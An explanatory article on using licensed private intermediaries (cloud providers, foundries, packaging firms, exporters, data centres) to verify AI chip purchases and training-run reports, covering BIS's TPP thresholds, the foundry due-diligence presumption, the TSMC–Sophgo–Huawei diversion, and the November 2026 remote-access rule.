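# Licensed intermediaries for verifying AI compute purchases and training-run reports

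## What a licensed intermediary for AI compute is

A licensed intermediary for AI compute is a private firm officially approved to act between a government regulator and the companies that buy AI chips, rent computing power or train large AI models. Depending on the scheme, it checks those companies, keeps records on them, reports on them or refuses to serve them, and it can lose its approval. "Compute" means the computing power used to train and run AI models, which comes from thousands of specialised chips working together. The United States has written parts of this arrangement into its export controls, while other parts exist only as proposals from researchers and advisory bodies.

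A regulator that wants to know who is training a very large model could ask every developer to declare its own training, which is inexpensive but depends on the developer's honesty. It could send inspectors into every data centre, which would take a large technical staff and legal access to buildings in many countries. Or it could require the few firms that supply computing power on that scale to say which customers are using it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues for the third approach. One provider typically serves several AI companies and can already identify the few customers whose usage is large enough to matter.

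### Why developers' own reports are not enough

Private companies do most of the work on the largest models, so governments mainly know what those companies choose or have to tell them. Heim and colleagues doubted that such reports are always reliable, because companies have growing incentives to obscure their results. Their case study was Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. The order required developers to report very large training runs, how they protected their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), and the results of adversarial safety tests, but it specified no method for verifying these reports.

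The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, likewise concluded that self-reporting does not replace outside checks. According to the brief, nobody can yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove its properties to another party. Outsiders can much more easily establish how much compute a developer has and how it divides that compute between training models and running them.

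Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why compute is easier to oversee than the other technical ingredients of AI, data and algorithms. Large-scale training is hard to hide because it often needs thousands of chips in one facility and a lot of electricity. Suppliers can withhold chips from a buyer, which is harder to do with code because anyone with a copy can share it. Computing power is also measurable, and only a few companies can make the best chips.

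A supplier's records give the regulator a second figure to compare with the developer's. If a developer reports a run well below a reporting threshold, but its cloud provider billed it for three times the computing it reported, the regulator has reason to ask why. The gap alone doesn't prove misreporting because, as Heim and colleagues noted, the developer may have trained several smaller models instead of one large one, and it could show the provider that it did. The regulator now also has to trust the provider's records or find a way to check them.

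Companies' own statements are just as unreliable when chips are bought and made. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. It based its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) partly on the finding that firms seeking to divert chips may misstate a chip's performance to the factory that makes it.

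### Regulator, intermediary, target

This vocabulary comes from the study of regulation. In *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries*, Abbott and Levi-Faur (2017) observed that scholars usually describe regulation as a relationship between a rule-maker and a rule-taker. They proposed a three-party model (R → I → T), in which a regulator (R) acts through an intermediary (I) to influence a target (T), the party whose behaviour the rule is meant to change. In the case above, the regulator might be BIS, the intermediary a cloud provider and the target an AI developer.

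A regulator brings in an intermediary to supply what it lacks, usually access, expertise or staff. A cloud provider has all three for checking its customers, since it holds the contract, runs the machines and meters the usage. Its independence is more doubtful because those customers pay it.

One firm can also be both a target and an intermediary. A data-centre operator is the target when a chip exporter checks it and the intermediary when it checks its own customers. In *Enriching the RIT framework*, Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal discuss such chains and stress how intermediaries are selected and by whom. Selection matters here because a developer normally picks its own cloud provider. A government limits that choice when it publishes a list of approved providers.

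Governments have long used private firms this way. Airlines verify passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks check their customers and act to stop illicit money flows. Compute providers already have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material.

The idea of using licensed intermediaries for AI compute has several sources. Sastry and colleagues name a 2018 paper by T. Hwang as among the first to highlight the importance of compute for governing AI. Heim and colleagues drew on earlier proposals to apply banks' customer checks to cloud computing, and on the literature about intermediaries in other industries. The UN Scientific Advisory Board later adapted their scheme to an international setting. The American chip rules come instead from export controls meant to keep advanced computing out of Chinese military programmes, and requests from foundries for clearer guidance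 prompted some of the duties in them. These texts share a mechanism but have different aims, and a design that serves export control well may do little for AI safety.

### Purchases and training reports

The channel carries information about who is buying or renting AI chips, and about who is training large models and how much compute they are using. Sastry and colleagues treat these as separate policies, with an international chip registry for purchases and mandatory reports from cloud providers and developers for training compute.

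Buying and renting belong together because a company that cannot do one may do the other. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Chinese companies in the mid-2020s could not lawfully buy the most advanced American chips but apparently could rent time on them in other countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose up the list of chip importers. BIS had earlier advised that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations because the seller shipped nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes that guidance and describes the rule of November 2026 as a significant exception to it. BIS maintains that its existing ban already covered such rentals.

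A regulator that wants to follow both the hardware and the models needs purchase records and training reports, and different firms can supply each. A record that a data centre received 10,000 chips does not show whether they were used to train one large model or to answer chatbot queries. A training report describes one use of some chips, but not where those chips go next.

### How the rules measure compute

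An operation is a single arithmetic step, typically one multiplication or one addition. Training a model means performing an enormous number of operations on data to set the model's weights, and the size of a training run is usually measured by the total number of operations. AI accelerators, such as Nvidia's H100, are the chips that perform them. A cluster is a group of linked computers, each containing several accelerators, that can work on one task. A data centre houses clusters and supplies their power and cooling.

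Export controls need a measure of the chip itself. BIS at first multiplied a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second by the bit length of the numbers it was handling. Exporters complained that nobody had defined "operation". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced that measure with total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate steps per second) × (bit length)

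A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third, so it counts as two operations. TPP uses the chip's theoretical peak speed, summed over all its processing units. If a chip can handle several bit lengths, the highest result counts. An H100 performs about 495 trillion such steps per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, but the bit length is half, so the TPP is the same.

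A compute threshold is the level at which a duty begins, and rules set thresholds for different things, including single chips and collections of chips. The main threshold for a single chip is a TPP of 4,800, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), and a lower threshold of 1,600 applies under further conditions. An H100 has more than three times the TPP of the main threshold. Under the export regulations as CustomsMobile reproduces them, licence applicants must add up the TPP of every chip in a collection. The November 2026 rule uses such a sum. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule requires a licence for advanced chips when the supplier knows they are going to a data centre that will give certain companies access to more than 12 million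 aggregate TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country on a US restricted list. Linked data centres that share workloads count together. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) relays an estimate that the threshold equals about 750 H100s, which agrees with the formula.

Executive Order 14110 set two other reporting thresholds. Owners of a cluster had to report it if it could exceed 10^20 operations per second (about 100,000 H100s at peak) and had fast enough internal networking. Developers had to report a training run of more than 10^26 operations. Heim and colleagues estimated that such a run would take around 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34 per cent of the chips' peak speed. That estimate looks high, because the same assumptions give about 38,000 chips when using the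 H100's peak speed on 16-bit numbers.

TPP, a measure of speed, is easy to confuse with a training threshold, which counts total operations. At the same 34 per cent, a cluster at exactly 12 million TPP would need more than twelve years to complete 10^26 operations. The export rule therefore covers far smaller customers than a 10^26 threshold for training reports would. Fixed thresholds also become outdated as better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, which is why Heim and colleagues wanted regulators to keep re-evaluating the threshold.

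### From chip designer to developer

The channel follows the supply chain. A company such as Nvidia designs the chip. A foundry, which BIS calls a front-end fabricator, manufactures it, and an outsourced assembly and test (OSAT) company may then package and test it. An exporter ships the finished chips, or servers containing them, to a data-centre operator. A cloud provider rents out the capacity, and a developer uses it to train or run models. One company often handles several of these stages. Large cloud providers own data centres, Google builds them for its own AI products, and Meta supplies computing power mainly to its own teams. Heim and colleagues still count such firms as compute providers, so that a company cannot escape the duties by labelling its usage internal.

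The AI chip supply chain is most concentrated near the top. TSMC of Taiwan manufactures about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Sastry and colleagues found that a small number of firms also dominate chip design and the extreme-ultraviolet lithography that prints the finest circuits. The chain is concentrated again at the large cloud providers, which include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud and Oracle in the United States and Alibaba and Tencent in China. There are far fewer providers with the capacity for the largest models than there are banks, which is one reason to expect customer checks to be more manageable here than in finance. Between the chipmakers and the large cloud providers, chips pass through exporters, resellers and smaller data centres, where the trade is not concentrated in so few firms.

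What a firm can know also depends on its position in the supply chain. A foundry handles a chip before it has a user, while a cloud provider can see who is using its chips and how, but only on its own machines.

### Recording, verifying, reporting and refusing

An intermediary may hold any of four powers. Heim and colleagues describe record keeping, verification and enforcement, and treat reporting to the authorities as a related but distinct duty. (They add a security role, which protects models from theft and is not a check on customers.)

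Recording means keeping information about customers and their usage. Providers already do much of this for billing, and they can keep the records themselves until an incident or a warrant requires sharing them.

The basic form of verification is Know Your Customer (KYC), a set of checks from banking that establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants the service for. BIS now expects a chip exporter to obtain records of a foreign data centre's own KYC checks, so the exporter has to learn something about its customer's customers. A provider can also compare what a customer runs with what the customer declared, but how well it can do this without reading the customer's code is a separate technical problem.

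Reporting means sending information to an authority, either on request or automatically. In many cases, Heim and colleagues would have authorities request information under existing legal powers, but they see a better case for automatic reports when a customer begins a very large training run.

Refusing means withholding chips or compute. A provider might deny access until a developer proves it has notified the government, or might slow a suspicious workload while someone investigates, much as a bank holds a payment.

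A provider can use one of these powers without using the others. It may cut off a customer on a tip from law enforcement without finding a violation itself, or it may find a violation and report it while the customer's work continues. Under Executive Order 14110, the Commerce Department proposed that US providers identify their foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs. The proposal mostly involved recording and reporting, with some verification of identity. Providers would have had to refuse service only in narrow circumstances involving foreign customers and malicious cyber activity. The UN Scientific Advisory Board outlined a scheme that relies more on verification and refusal, in which the developer notifies its government or an international body and the provider confirms the notification before releasing large-scale compute.

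### Licensing the intermediary and licensing the developer

A developer's licence permits a firm to train or release a model, whereas an intermediary's licence permits it to supply compute or to vouch for those who use it. Either licence can exist without the other, or they can be combined so that licensed providers serve only licensed developers. The Board thought its notification scheme could grow into a system in which developers register before they get access to large-scale compute. Heim and colleagues suggested licensing compute providers as some governments license operators of critical infrastructure, and making a provider's access to the newest chips depend on its compliance. Revoking a developer's licence stops that developer's project, but revoking a large provider's licence may cut off all its customers, which could make a regulator reluctant to act.

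An ordinary US export licence authorises a particular transaction and does not entitle its holder to vouch for anyone. Many firms with checking duties today, including exporters and data-centre operators, have them because the law imposes them on everyone in the trade, and these firms hold no special status that BIS could withdraw. The closest equivalent to a licensed intermediary in current US rules is at the top of the supply chain, where BIS keeps lists of approved chip designers and packaging companies, and foundries may accept their statements about a chip.

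## Approved chip designers, foundries and packaging firms

Before a foundry ships a chip, it has to know whether US export controls cover it. Until January 2025, foundries relied largely on the designer's description. That month, BIS issued a due-diligence rule under which foundries must assume that an advanced chip is controlled. The rule includes two lists of firms whose statements about a chip can remove that assumption. BIS has since amended the scheme twice, in April and November 2026.

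### Why foundries could not check their customers' claims

The controls depend mainly on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is hard for a foundry to work out. The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that a foundry's contract may forbid it to analyse the customer's design file. Even a foundry that can open the file may struggle to estimate the chip's performance from it.

Packaging adds another difficulty. A foundry prints many copies of a design on a silicon wafer, and each copy, once cut out, is called a die. A packaging firm then mounts one or more dies in the finished chip, sometimes next to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast stacked memory that AI accelerators use. The designer often hires the packaging firm separately, so it could order dies that look harmless to the foundry and have them combined into a product above the control threshold.

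In 2023, BIS issued guidance that made it a "red flag" if a product had more than 50 billion transistors and contained HBM. A red flag obliges a company to make enquiries before it proceeds. BIS later concluded that chips with fewer transistors could also reach the controlled performance level, but the guidance did not cover a foundry with an order for a 49-billion-transistor chip.

### TSMC, Sophgo and Huawei

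The best-known failure at this stage of the supply chain involved TSMC, the largest foundry, and Huawei, the Chinese electronics company. Huawei has been on BIS's Entity List since 2019, which means it needs a licence to receive US-controlled goods. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, but in October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found a TSMC-made die inside Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerator. The die matched one TSMC had been making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC halted shipments to Sophgo and notified the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

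Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies wrote in March 2025 that, according to government officials, TSMC had made more than 2 million Ascend 910B dies that ended up with Huawei. The next month, Reuters reported an estimate of nearly 3 million from Lennart Heim of the research organisation RAND. Reuters also reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, since fines for export violations can reach twice the value of the transactions. The investigation was still open, and the US government had not announced a fine.

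If the public account is right, Sophgo deceived TSMC about whom the chips were for. TSMC knew which company was paying and what it was making for that company, but it could not track the dies after they left. An outside laboratory exposed the diversion by opening a finished product, but most of the dies had probably left TSMC by then.

BIS added Sophgo and 15 other entities in China and Singapore to the Entity List in January 2025, alongside the foundry rule. The rule does not mention the Sophgo case, but its preamble reports persistent attempts to get around the controls through intermediaries and shell companies, and concludes that a foundry should no longer classify a chip solely on the customer's attestation.

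### How the presumption works

The rule covers logic chips made with a "16/14 nanometre" or more advanced process, and any logic chip with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind used in modern processes. A foundry or OSAT company that wants to ship such a chip must presume that the chip belongs to category 3A090.a, the US control-list entry for the most powerful data-centre chips. Unless it can overcome the presumption, it must follow every licence requirement for that category. The presumption binds only foundries and OSAT companies, not other sellers such as laptop retailers.

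BIS built the test around facts that these companies can establish. A foundry knows which process it used. The number of transistors follows from the process and the size of the die:

approximate transistor count = transistors the process can fit per mm² × die area in mm²

At a density of 90 million transistors per square millimetre, for example, a die of about 333 mm² reaches 30 billion. The foundry can calculate this without opening the design file, but it has to ask whoever does the packaging how many dies will share a package.

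A high count does not make a chip an AI accelerator, because a big laptop or networking processor can have just as many transistors. BIS therefore gave foundries several ways to overcome the presumption:

- **An approved designer.** The US government has vetted the company and put it on a public list. The foundry can accept its statement of the chip's TPP and performance density (roughly, TPP divided by the area of the die).
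- **An authorised designer.** The company is not on the list, but it has its headquarters in Taiwan or in a country from one of two groups, A:1 and A:5, made up mostly of US allies and members of export-control agreements. It must have no base or ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country such as China. It must also give the foundry details about itself, which the foundry reports to BIS every quarter.
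- **The foundry's own packaging.** A foundry that packages the chip itself, outside Macau and the embargoed countries, can attest that the finished product has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
- **An approved OSAT company.** A listed packaging firm can make the same attestation.

For chips without HBM, the ceiling in both attestations rises to 35 billion transistors for shipments in 2027 and to 40 billion from 2029. The preamble gives no figure for 2028. A 33-billion-transistor chip without HBM would exceed the ceiling if shipped in December 2026 but not if shipped in January 2027.

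An Nvidia accelerator that actually exceeds the performance threshold remains controlled even if Nvidia's approved status overcomes the presumption, and the usual licence rules for its destination apply. Nvidia's place on the list only means that the foundry may rely on what Nvidia says about the chip.

Chipmakers' main complaint about the packaging attestation was its timing. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Public Comment on January 16 IFR* (2025) pointed out that the foundry needs the OSAT company's statement before it ships the wafer, when there is no finished package to examine. The packager therefore has to attest to a plan. This weakens the check where BIS feared deception, because a customer that intends to combine dies later can submit an innocent-looking plan. A packager that does the final assembly itself would at least see any departure from the plan.

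The association also said that a firm offering only testing services cannot verify a transistor count, although the rule allowed such firms to apply for approval. It asked BIS to exempt small prototype batches and chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors. It also asked BIS to leave "dummy" transistors out of the count, since they do no computing and only help the factory produce an even surface. BIS's formula seems to include them, because it is based on the number of transistors that could fit on the die, not the number the designer put there. The association represents the companies that bear these costs, but its objection about timing is practical and does not depend on their interests.

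### Getting on and off the lists

The first list of approved designers had 33 companies, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Alphabet and Qualcomm, as well as Boeing, Sony and the payments company Block. The first list of approved outsourced semiconductor assembly and test (OSAT) companies had 24, including Amkor, ASE, Samsung and TSMC. Intel and IBM were on both lists.

These companies did not have to apply. For the OSAT list, BIS looked for firms that already handled advanced logic chips and were headquartered outside Macau and the embargoed countries. It then vetted each firm with other agencies, using public and government-held information. BIS promised to follow up with the companies on both initial lists to make sure they kept complying.

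To join later, a company sends BIS a request describing its identity, ownership and record-keeping, and certifies that it will follow the rules. The End-User Review Committee, which includes several government agencies, decides whether to approve the request. It considers whether the applicant has a clean export-control record, has dealt only in appropriate end uses, and can guard against diversion and misuse of computing resources. It also considers the applicant's relationships with US and foreign companies, the export controls of its home country, and whether the committee needs to inspect its site first.

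BIS bars companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an arms-embargoed country from both lists because they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. Applicants also need experience in designing, assembling, testing or packaging chips, or credible plans to do so, so that they can judge what they are vouching for.

The committee can revise, suspend or revoke all or part of a listing, using the same factors as for admission, and any member can propose a removal. A listed company must promptly report material changes to the facts in its application, such as a new owner, and must keep its records in case BIS investigates. It may also ask to be removed. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained that the rule did not say whether a parent's approval covers its subsidiaries. This matters because a subsidiary abroad may have different managers and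 customers from the company the committee vetted.

### Quarterly reports, and who is missing from them

Foundries report on authorised designers within about a month of the end of each quarter. The report gives the designer's name, address and contact person, and describes the chips sold that are, or are presumed to be, controlled, with product names and quantities. Foundries attach a completed KYC form.

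The form asks whether the designer is a legitimate business and whether it, or anyone else in the transaction, appears on the US government's combined list of restricted parties. It also asks about general warning signs, such as a freight forwarder named as the final destination or a customer who seems to be paying too much. A "yes" that the foundry cannot explain is a red flag that it must investigate before going ahead. If the foundry still can't resolve it, it should ask BIS for advice or apply for a licence.

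There are many chip designers but only a few foundries that can make chips this advanced, so BIS wanted the reporting duty "placed on the companies who are best positioned to provide information". A foundry can itself report how many chips it sold, but much of the other information, including the answers about ownership and business purpose, still comes from the designer.

Foundries do not have to file these quarterly reports on approved designers, but they must still run technical and KYC checks on them. BIS vets designers before adding them to the list, and then stops receiving a routine record of who ordered which chips and how many. It says it monitors licensing and trade data and can impose reporting requirements on a listed company that causes concern. Nvidia and the other large designers on the list account for most of the world's AI chips, so the quarterly reports mainly cover smaller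 and newer firms.

That may be a reasonable trade-off for export control, since an unknown start-up is more likely than Nvidia to be a front for Huawei. It is less useful to a regulator that wants to count AI chips, because the reports leave out the designers with the largest orders. It also makes the original vetting harder to correct. If an approved designer changes hands or starts to misdescribe its chips, BIS has to learn of it from the designer, a foundry's suspicions or trade data.

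### A new designer's order, from 2025 to 2027

Suppose a start-up in Munich designs an AI chip with two 250 mm² dies, and a foundry in Taiwan makes them with a process that fits 90 million transistors per square millimetre. Each die has 22.5 billion transistors, which looks safe, but the finished package has 45 billion.

Under the 2025 text, neither the foundry nor an approved OSAT company can clear this chip by counting transistors. The start-up is too new to be an approved designer, but it can be an authorised one because its headquarters are in Germany and it has no parent in an embargoed country. Once the start-up gives the foundry its details and the foundry completes the KYC form, the presumption no longer applies. If the foundry ships the chips in June 2025, it must report the sale by 31 August.

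This easy form of authorised status was due to end on 13 April 2026. After that, a designer would also have to apply for approval and would remain authorised for only 180 days after applying. Less than a week before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved it to 31 December 2026. The agency wanted to give designers more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications. It expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers. Nothing changed for the Munich firm, and the foundry kept shipping and reporting.

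The November 2026 rule made losing that status more serious. According to National Law Review, a new provision requires a licence for a chip in category 3A090.a, whatever its destination, if its designer is neither approved nor authorised. The 2025 rule had relied on a worldwide licence requirement from the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era scheme for rationing AI chips by country. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that companies were then unsure which parts of it still applied. According to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), the November rule limited the general requirement to particular countries. The new provision restores a worldwide requirement only for chips whose designers are neither approved nor authorised.

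If the Munich firm applies for approval on 31 December 2026, it should stay authorised until 29 June 2027. If the committee has not approved it by then, the foundry will need a licence even to send the chips back to Germany. Applying earlier could end the authorisation sooner, because the 2025 preamble counts the 180 days from the date of submission. An application made on 1 September 2026 would keep the firm authorised only until 28 February 2027.

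BIS has been less clear about firms that apply after 31 December 2026. The April notice says that BIS must receive applications by that date, which sounds like a final deadline. The 2025 preamble, however, lets a company that applies after the changeover date become authorised for 180 days. The April rule changed only the date in the regulation, so the older reading probably still holds, but a designer would be unwise to depend on it.

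Another case is the same firm based in Singapore, with a simpler product that has one 22.5-billion-transistor die. It could never have been an authorised designer, because Singapore is in neither of the qualifying country groups. Under the 2025 text that did not matter, because an approved OSAT company could attest that the package had fewer than 30 billion transistors, and the foundry could then ship it without a licence. The April extension did not change this. Since 19 November 2026, the foundry can no longer rely on that attestation for this designer, and needs either an approved designer or a licence.

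### The routes that remain

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) removed two of the ways to overcome the presumption, both transistor-count attestations, for designers that are located in certain countries or have their ultimate parent there. The countries are Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil and those in groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The United States restricts countries in these groups over national security, missile technology or arms embargoes. A designer in Munich whose ultimate parent is in Malaysia, for example, can use neither attestation.

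BIS said it wanted oversight of companies from these countries that use advanced factories elsewhere. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026), a report in the South Korean trade paper ETNews, describes the scheme that the change is meant to stop. Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, split a design so that each part stays below the transistor limit, and have a Korean or Taiwanese foundry make the parts. According to the same report, small and medium-sized designers without approved status had been the main users of the attestations. Six of the 24 approved OSAT companies are Korean, and they have lost some of the work their approval used to bring.

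The change shows that BIS had limited trust in the attestations. An approved packager can count a chip's transistors honestly without knowing who owns the designer, so a front company with a small chip would pass. BIS therefore made the designer's identity decisive in the countries it considers risky, whatever the size of the chip.

The position since 19 November 2026 is as follows.

| Designer | How a foundry can overcome the presumption |
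|---|---|
| On the approved list | The designer's own statement of performance, with no quarterly report |
| Headquarters in Taiwan or an A:1 or A:5 country, no link to a restricted country, not on the list | Authorised status until 31 December 2026, then for 180 days after applying; or a transistor-count attestation |
| Headquarters in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, not on the list | None until the designer gains approval |
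| Headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country | None, and the designer cannot apply for approval |
| Headquarters in a country outside all these groups, not on the list | A transistor-count attestation |

If the table shows no route, the foundry must apply for a licence. A&O Shearman reports that BIS starts from a presumption of denial for most chips going to China and other embargoed destinations. According to National Law Review, the change closed one of three ways Chinese companies obtained advanced computing power, which was to design their own chips and have foreign foundries make them.

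Some designers from friendly countries are also affected. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) singles out Israel, whose companies cannot become authorised designers because the country is in neither qualifying group. The licence requirement applies to their advanced chips immediately unless they already have approval.

A designer of ordinary chips in one of the five newly restricted countries may have trouble applying. The 2025 preamble describes applicants for the designer list as companies that plan to make at least one chip in the controlled category. The Singapore firm with the 22.5-billion-transistor chip may have no such plan, yet without approval its foundry would now have to apply for a licence. BIS is accepting comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, nearly three weeks after authorised status begins to require an application.

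## Exporters and data-centre operators as checks on the buyer

After a chip leaves the packaging plant, a regulator depends on the companies that sell it and the company that houses it. Exporters have long had to find out where a chip is going and who it is for. Since 19 November 2026, when the BIS rule on remote access took effect, they have also had to find out who will rent its computing power.

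### The 12 million TPP trigger

Under the rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a foreign data centre that supplies or will supply more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from China, Macau or another restricted country. BIS allows no licence exceptions, but it reviews applications case by case, so a large Chinese tenant does not automatically rule out a shipment.

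National Law Review converted the threshold into hardware, using a TPP of 15,832 for Nvidia's H100:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

A restricted company that rents 758 H100s is therefore just over the threshold. With Nvidia's newer B300, a company would cross it at only 223 chips, which is four racks' worth because Nvidia sells them in racks of 72. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer receive 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

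The threshold counts the computing power that goes to restricted companies, whatever the size of the data centre. Suppose a Norwegian operator has 10,000 H100s and rents 700 of them to a company in Shenzhen. That is about 11.1 million TPP, which is below the threshold, so the operator can keep buying chips without a licence. If it then rents the same company another 100 chips at a site in Sweden and runs the two sites as one pool, the total rises to about 12.7 million and its supplier needs a licence for the next shipment. BIS counts data centres together when their networks let them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data "as a unified whole", according to the definition quoted in The Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). An operator could keep its sites separate to stay below the threshold, but its customer would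 then find it harder to train one large model across them.

It is less clear what happens when two unrelated Chinese companies rent 400 H100s each. The Bureau of Industry and Security refers in its preamble to access for both "an entity" and "companies". The law firm Katten, in *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), advises operators to track the total for each customer group. A cautious operator would also add the groups together.

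Supplying chips to smaller data centres may also require a licence under an older provision. Since 2023, BIS has required a licence to export chips "for an entity" that is from a restricted country. According to Holland & Knight, BIS now reads that phrase to cover any data centre where such an entity is the buyer or remotely uses more than half of the computing power. A data centre with 400 H100s and a single Chinese tenant has only about 6.3 million TPP, but under this reading its chip supplier has needed a licence since 2023.

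Neither provision covers data centres inside the United States, because nobody exports the chips in them. This rule would not stop a Chinese company that can't rent 1,000 H100s in Norway from renting them in Texas.

### Who has to ask whom

The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" under US export rules includes awareness of a high probability, so an exporter can't protect itself by not asking. To show that it lacked knowledge, the exporter has to obtain information about the data centre's KYC checks that it can give to BIS. Those checks must cover whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls a customer, directly or indirectly. BIS wanted to stop companies from avoiding the rule by restructuring or spinning off a subsidiary.

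The data centre also has to check whom its customer is working with, because the rule applies if a customer from an unrestricted country is training models for a restricted company, taking part in that training or providing models to such a company. It would clearly apply to a start-up in Tokyo that rents 1,000 H100s to train a model for a client in Shanghai. Read literally, the last condition could also cover a European developer that trains a model for its own business and then sells access to a Chinese firm. BIS will presumably have to clarify how broadly it intends the rule to apply.

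If a data centre can't or won't answer, the exporter must treat this as a red flag. Unless the exporter resolves it, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use, and the shipment needs a licence. A data centre that wants more chips therefore has a strong reason to question its customers. However, the presumption doesn't address false answers. An operator that might lose its supply by admitting it can't identify a customer's owners might keep it by inventing them.

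What each company can check, and what it has to accept from someone else, changes along the chain.

| Link | What can be checked | What is only declared |
|---|---|---|
| Exporter to data centre | The operator's registration, listed owners and delivery address; whether it appears on a restricted-party list; whether it keeps records of customer checks | Who the tenants are, how much each will use, and whether this will change after delivery |
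| Data centre to its customer | The contract, the source of payment, public ownership records, and the number of chips allocated | Control through side agreements or nominee owners, and the purpose of the work |
| Customer to its own clients | Invoices or project records, if the data centre has a contractual right to audit them | Whom the customer is training for and who will receive the model |

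Katten recommends that operators obtain written statements about intended use, including model training. It also recommends contracts that ban resale and use by restricted companies, and that give the operator rights to audit, suspend and terminate. These clauses give an operator grounds to act on a suspicion, but the evidence that first raises it usually has to come from another source.

The duties continue after the sale. An exporter that ships without a licence must tell the recipient that a later change to the restricted use will need BIS approval. If the data centre then takes on a large Chinese tenant, BIS treats the change as a new transfer of the chips, even though nobody has moved them, and the owner or operator must apply for a licence. This applies even to an operator that bought the chips second-hand. Data centres that already had such tenants have 90 days from 19 November, or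 until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

Computing power used only for a "commercial recommender system", such as the software that ranks videos on a social network, is exempt if the supplier gives BIS a report covering the customer, the TPP involved and the checks performed. A system that generates text, images, code or other new content does not qualify, even if it also makes recommendations. The exemption relies heavily on the customer's statement about use, since the same H100s can rank videos and later train a language model. Katten also noticed that the preamble seems to contradict the exemption by stating that operators with such customers need a licence after 90 days.

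### Five new destinations and the Emirates

BIS decided that questions about tenants were not enough in some countries, so exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal, and will weigh each country's own export controls and its cooperation on enforcement. It also threatened governments that tolerate evasion with import restrictions or a lower status in the US export-control system.

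The requirement does not apply if the final recipient or user, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States. An American cloud company can therefore keep equipping a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, though the 12 million TPP control still applies if it rents to Chinese companies. In return, the exporter must report each month's shipments to BIS by the first business day of the next month. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) lists what the report must include: the parties and their roles, the parent companies, the destination, any additional users, the product, its TPP, the quantity and the date.

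These reports give BIS a running count of chips sent to American companies in five countries. Going by that list, they do not include serial numbers. If 5,000 chips go to a data centre in Johor and 500 of them leave a year later, the reports show how many chips should be there but don't help anyone identify a chip that turns up in Shenzhen.

The United Arab Emirates has easier terms. Most shipments there need a licence, but BIS starts from a presumption of approval. According to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), no licence is needed if the final recipient and every user are on a list of approved entities in the export regulations. The data-centre control still applies, so an approved Emirati operator needs permission to rent more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies.

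Among buyers of chips, the nearest thing to licensed intermediaries are the organisations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has approved by name and can let receive hardware that others must apply for. But the approval came out of a diplomatic bargain as well as a risk assessment. In its July 2026 announcement, listed in its *News and Updates*, BIS cited the Emirates' defence partnership with the United States, their commitment to prevent diversion and their promise of matching investment in American AI infrastructure. A country's investments are weak evidence of whether a particular data centre knows its tenants. The November rule abolished a separate approval scheme for data centres, the Data Center Validated End-User programme.

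### The dispute over legal authority

BIS presents the November rule as an extension of its existing power over exports. It says it is regulating chips and how people use them after export, as it has done for many other goods. Lawyers have doubts because BIS advised in 2009 that cloud computing fell outside its regulations, and it reaffirmed that advice in 2014.

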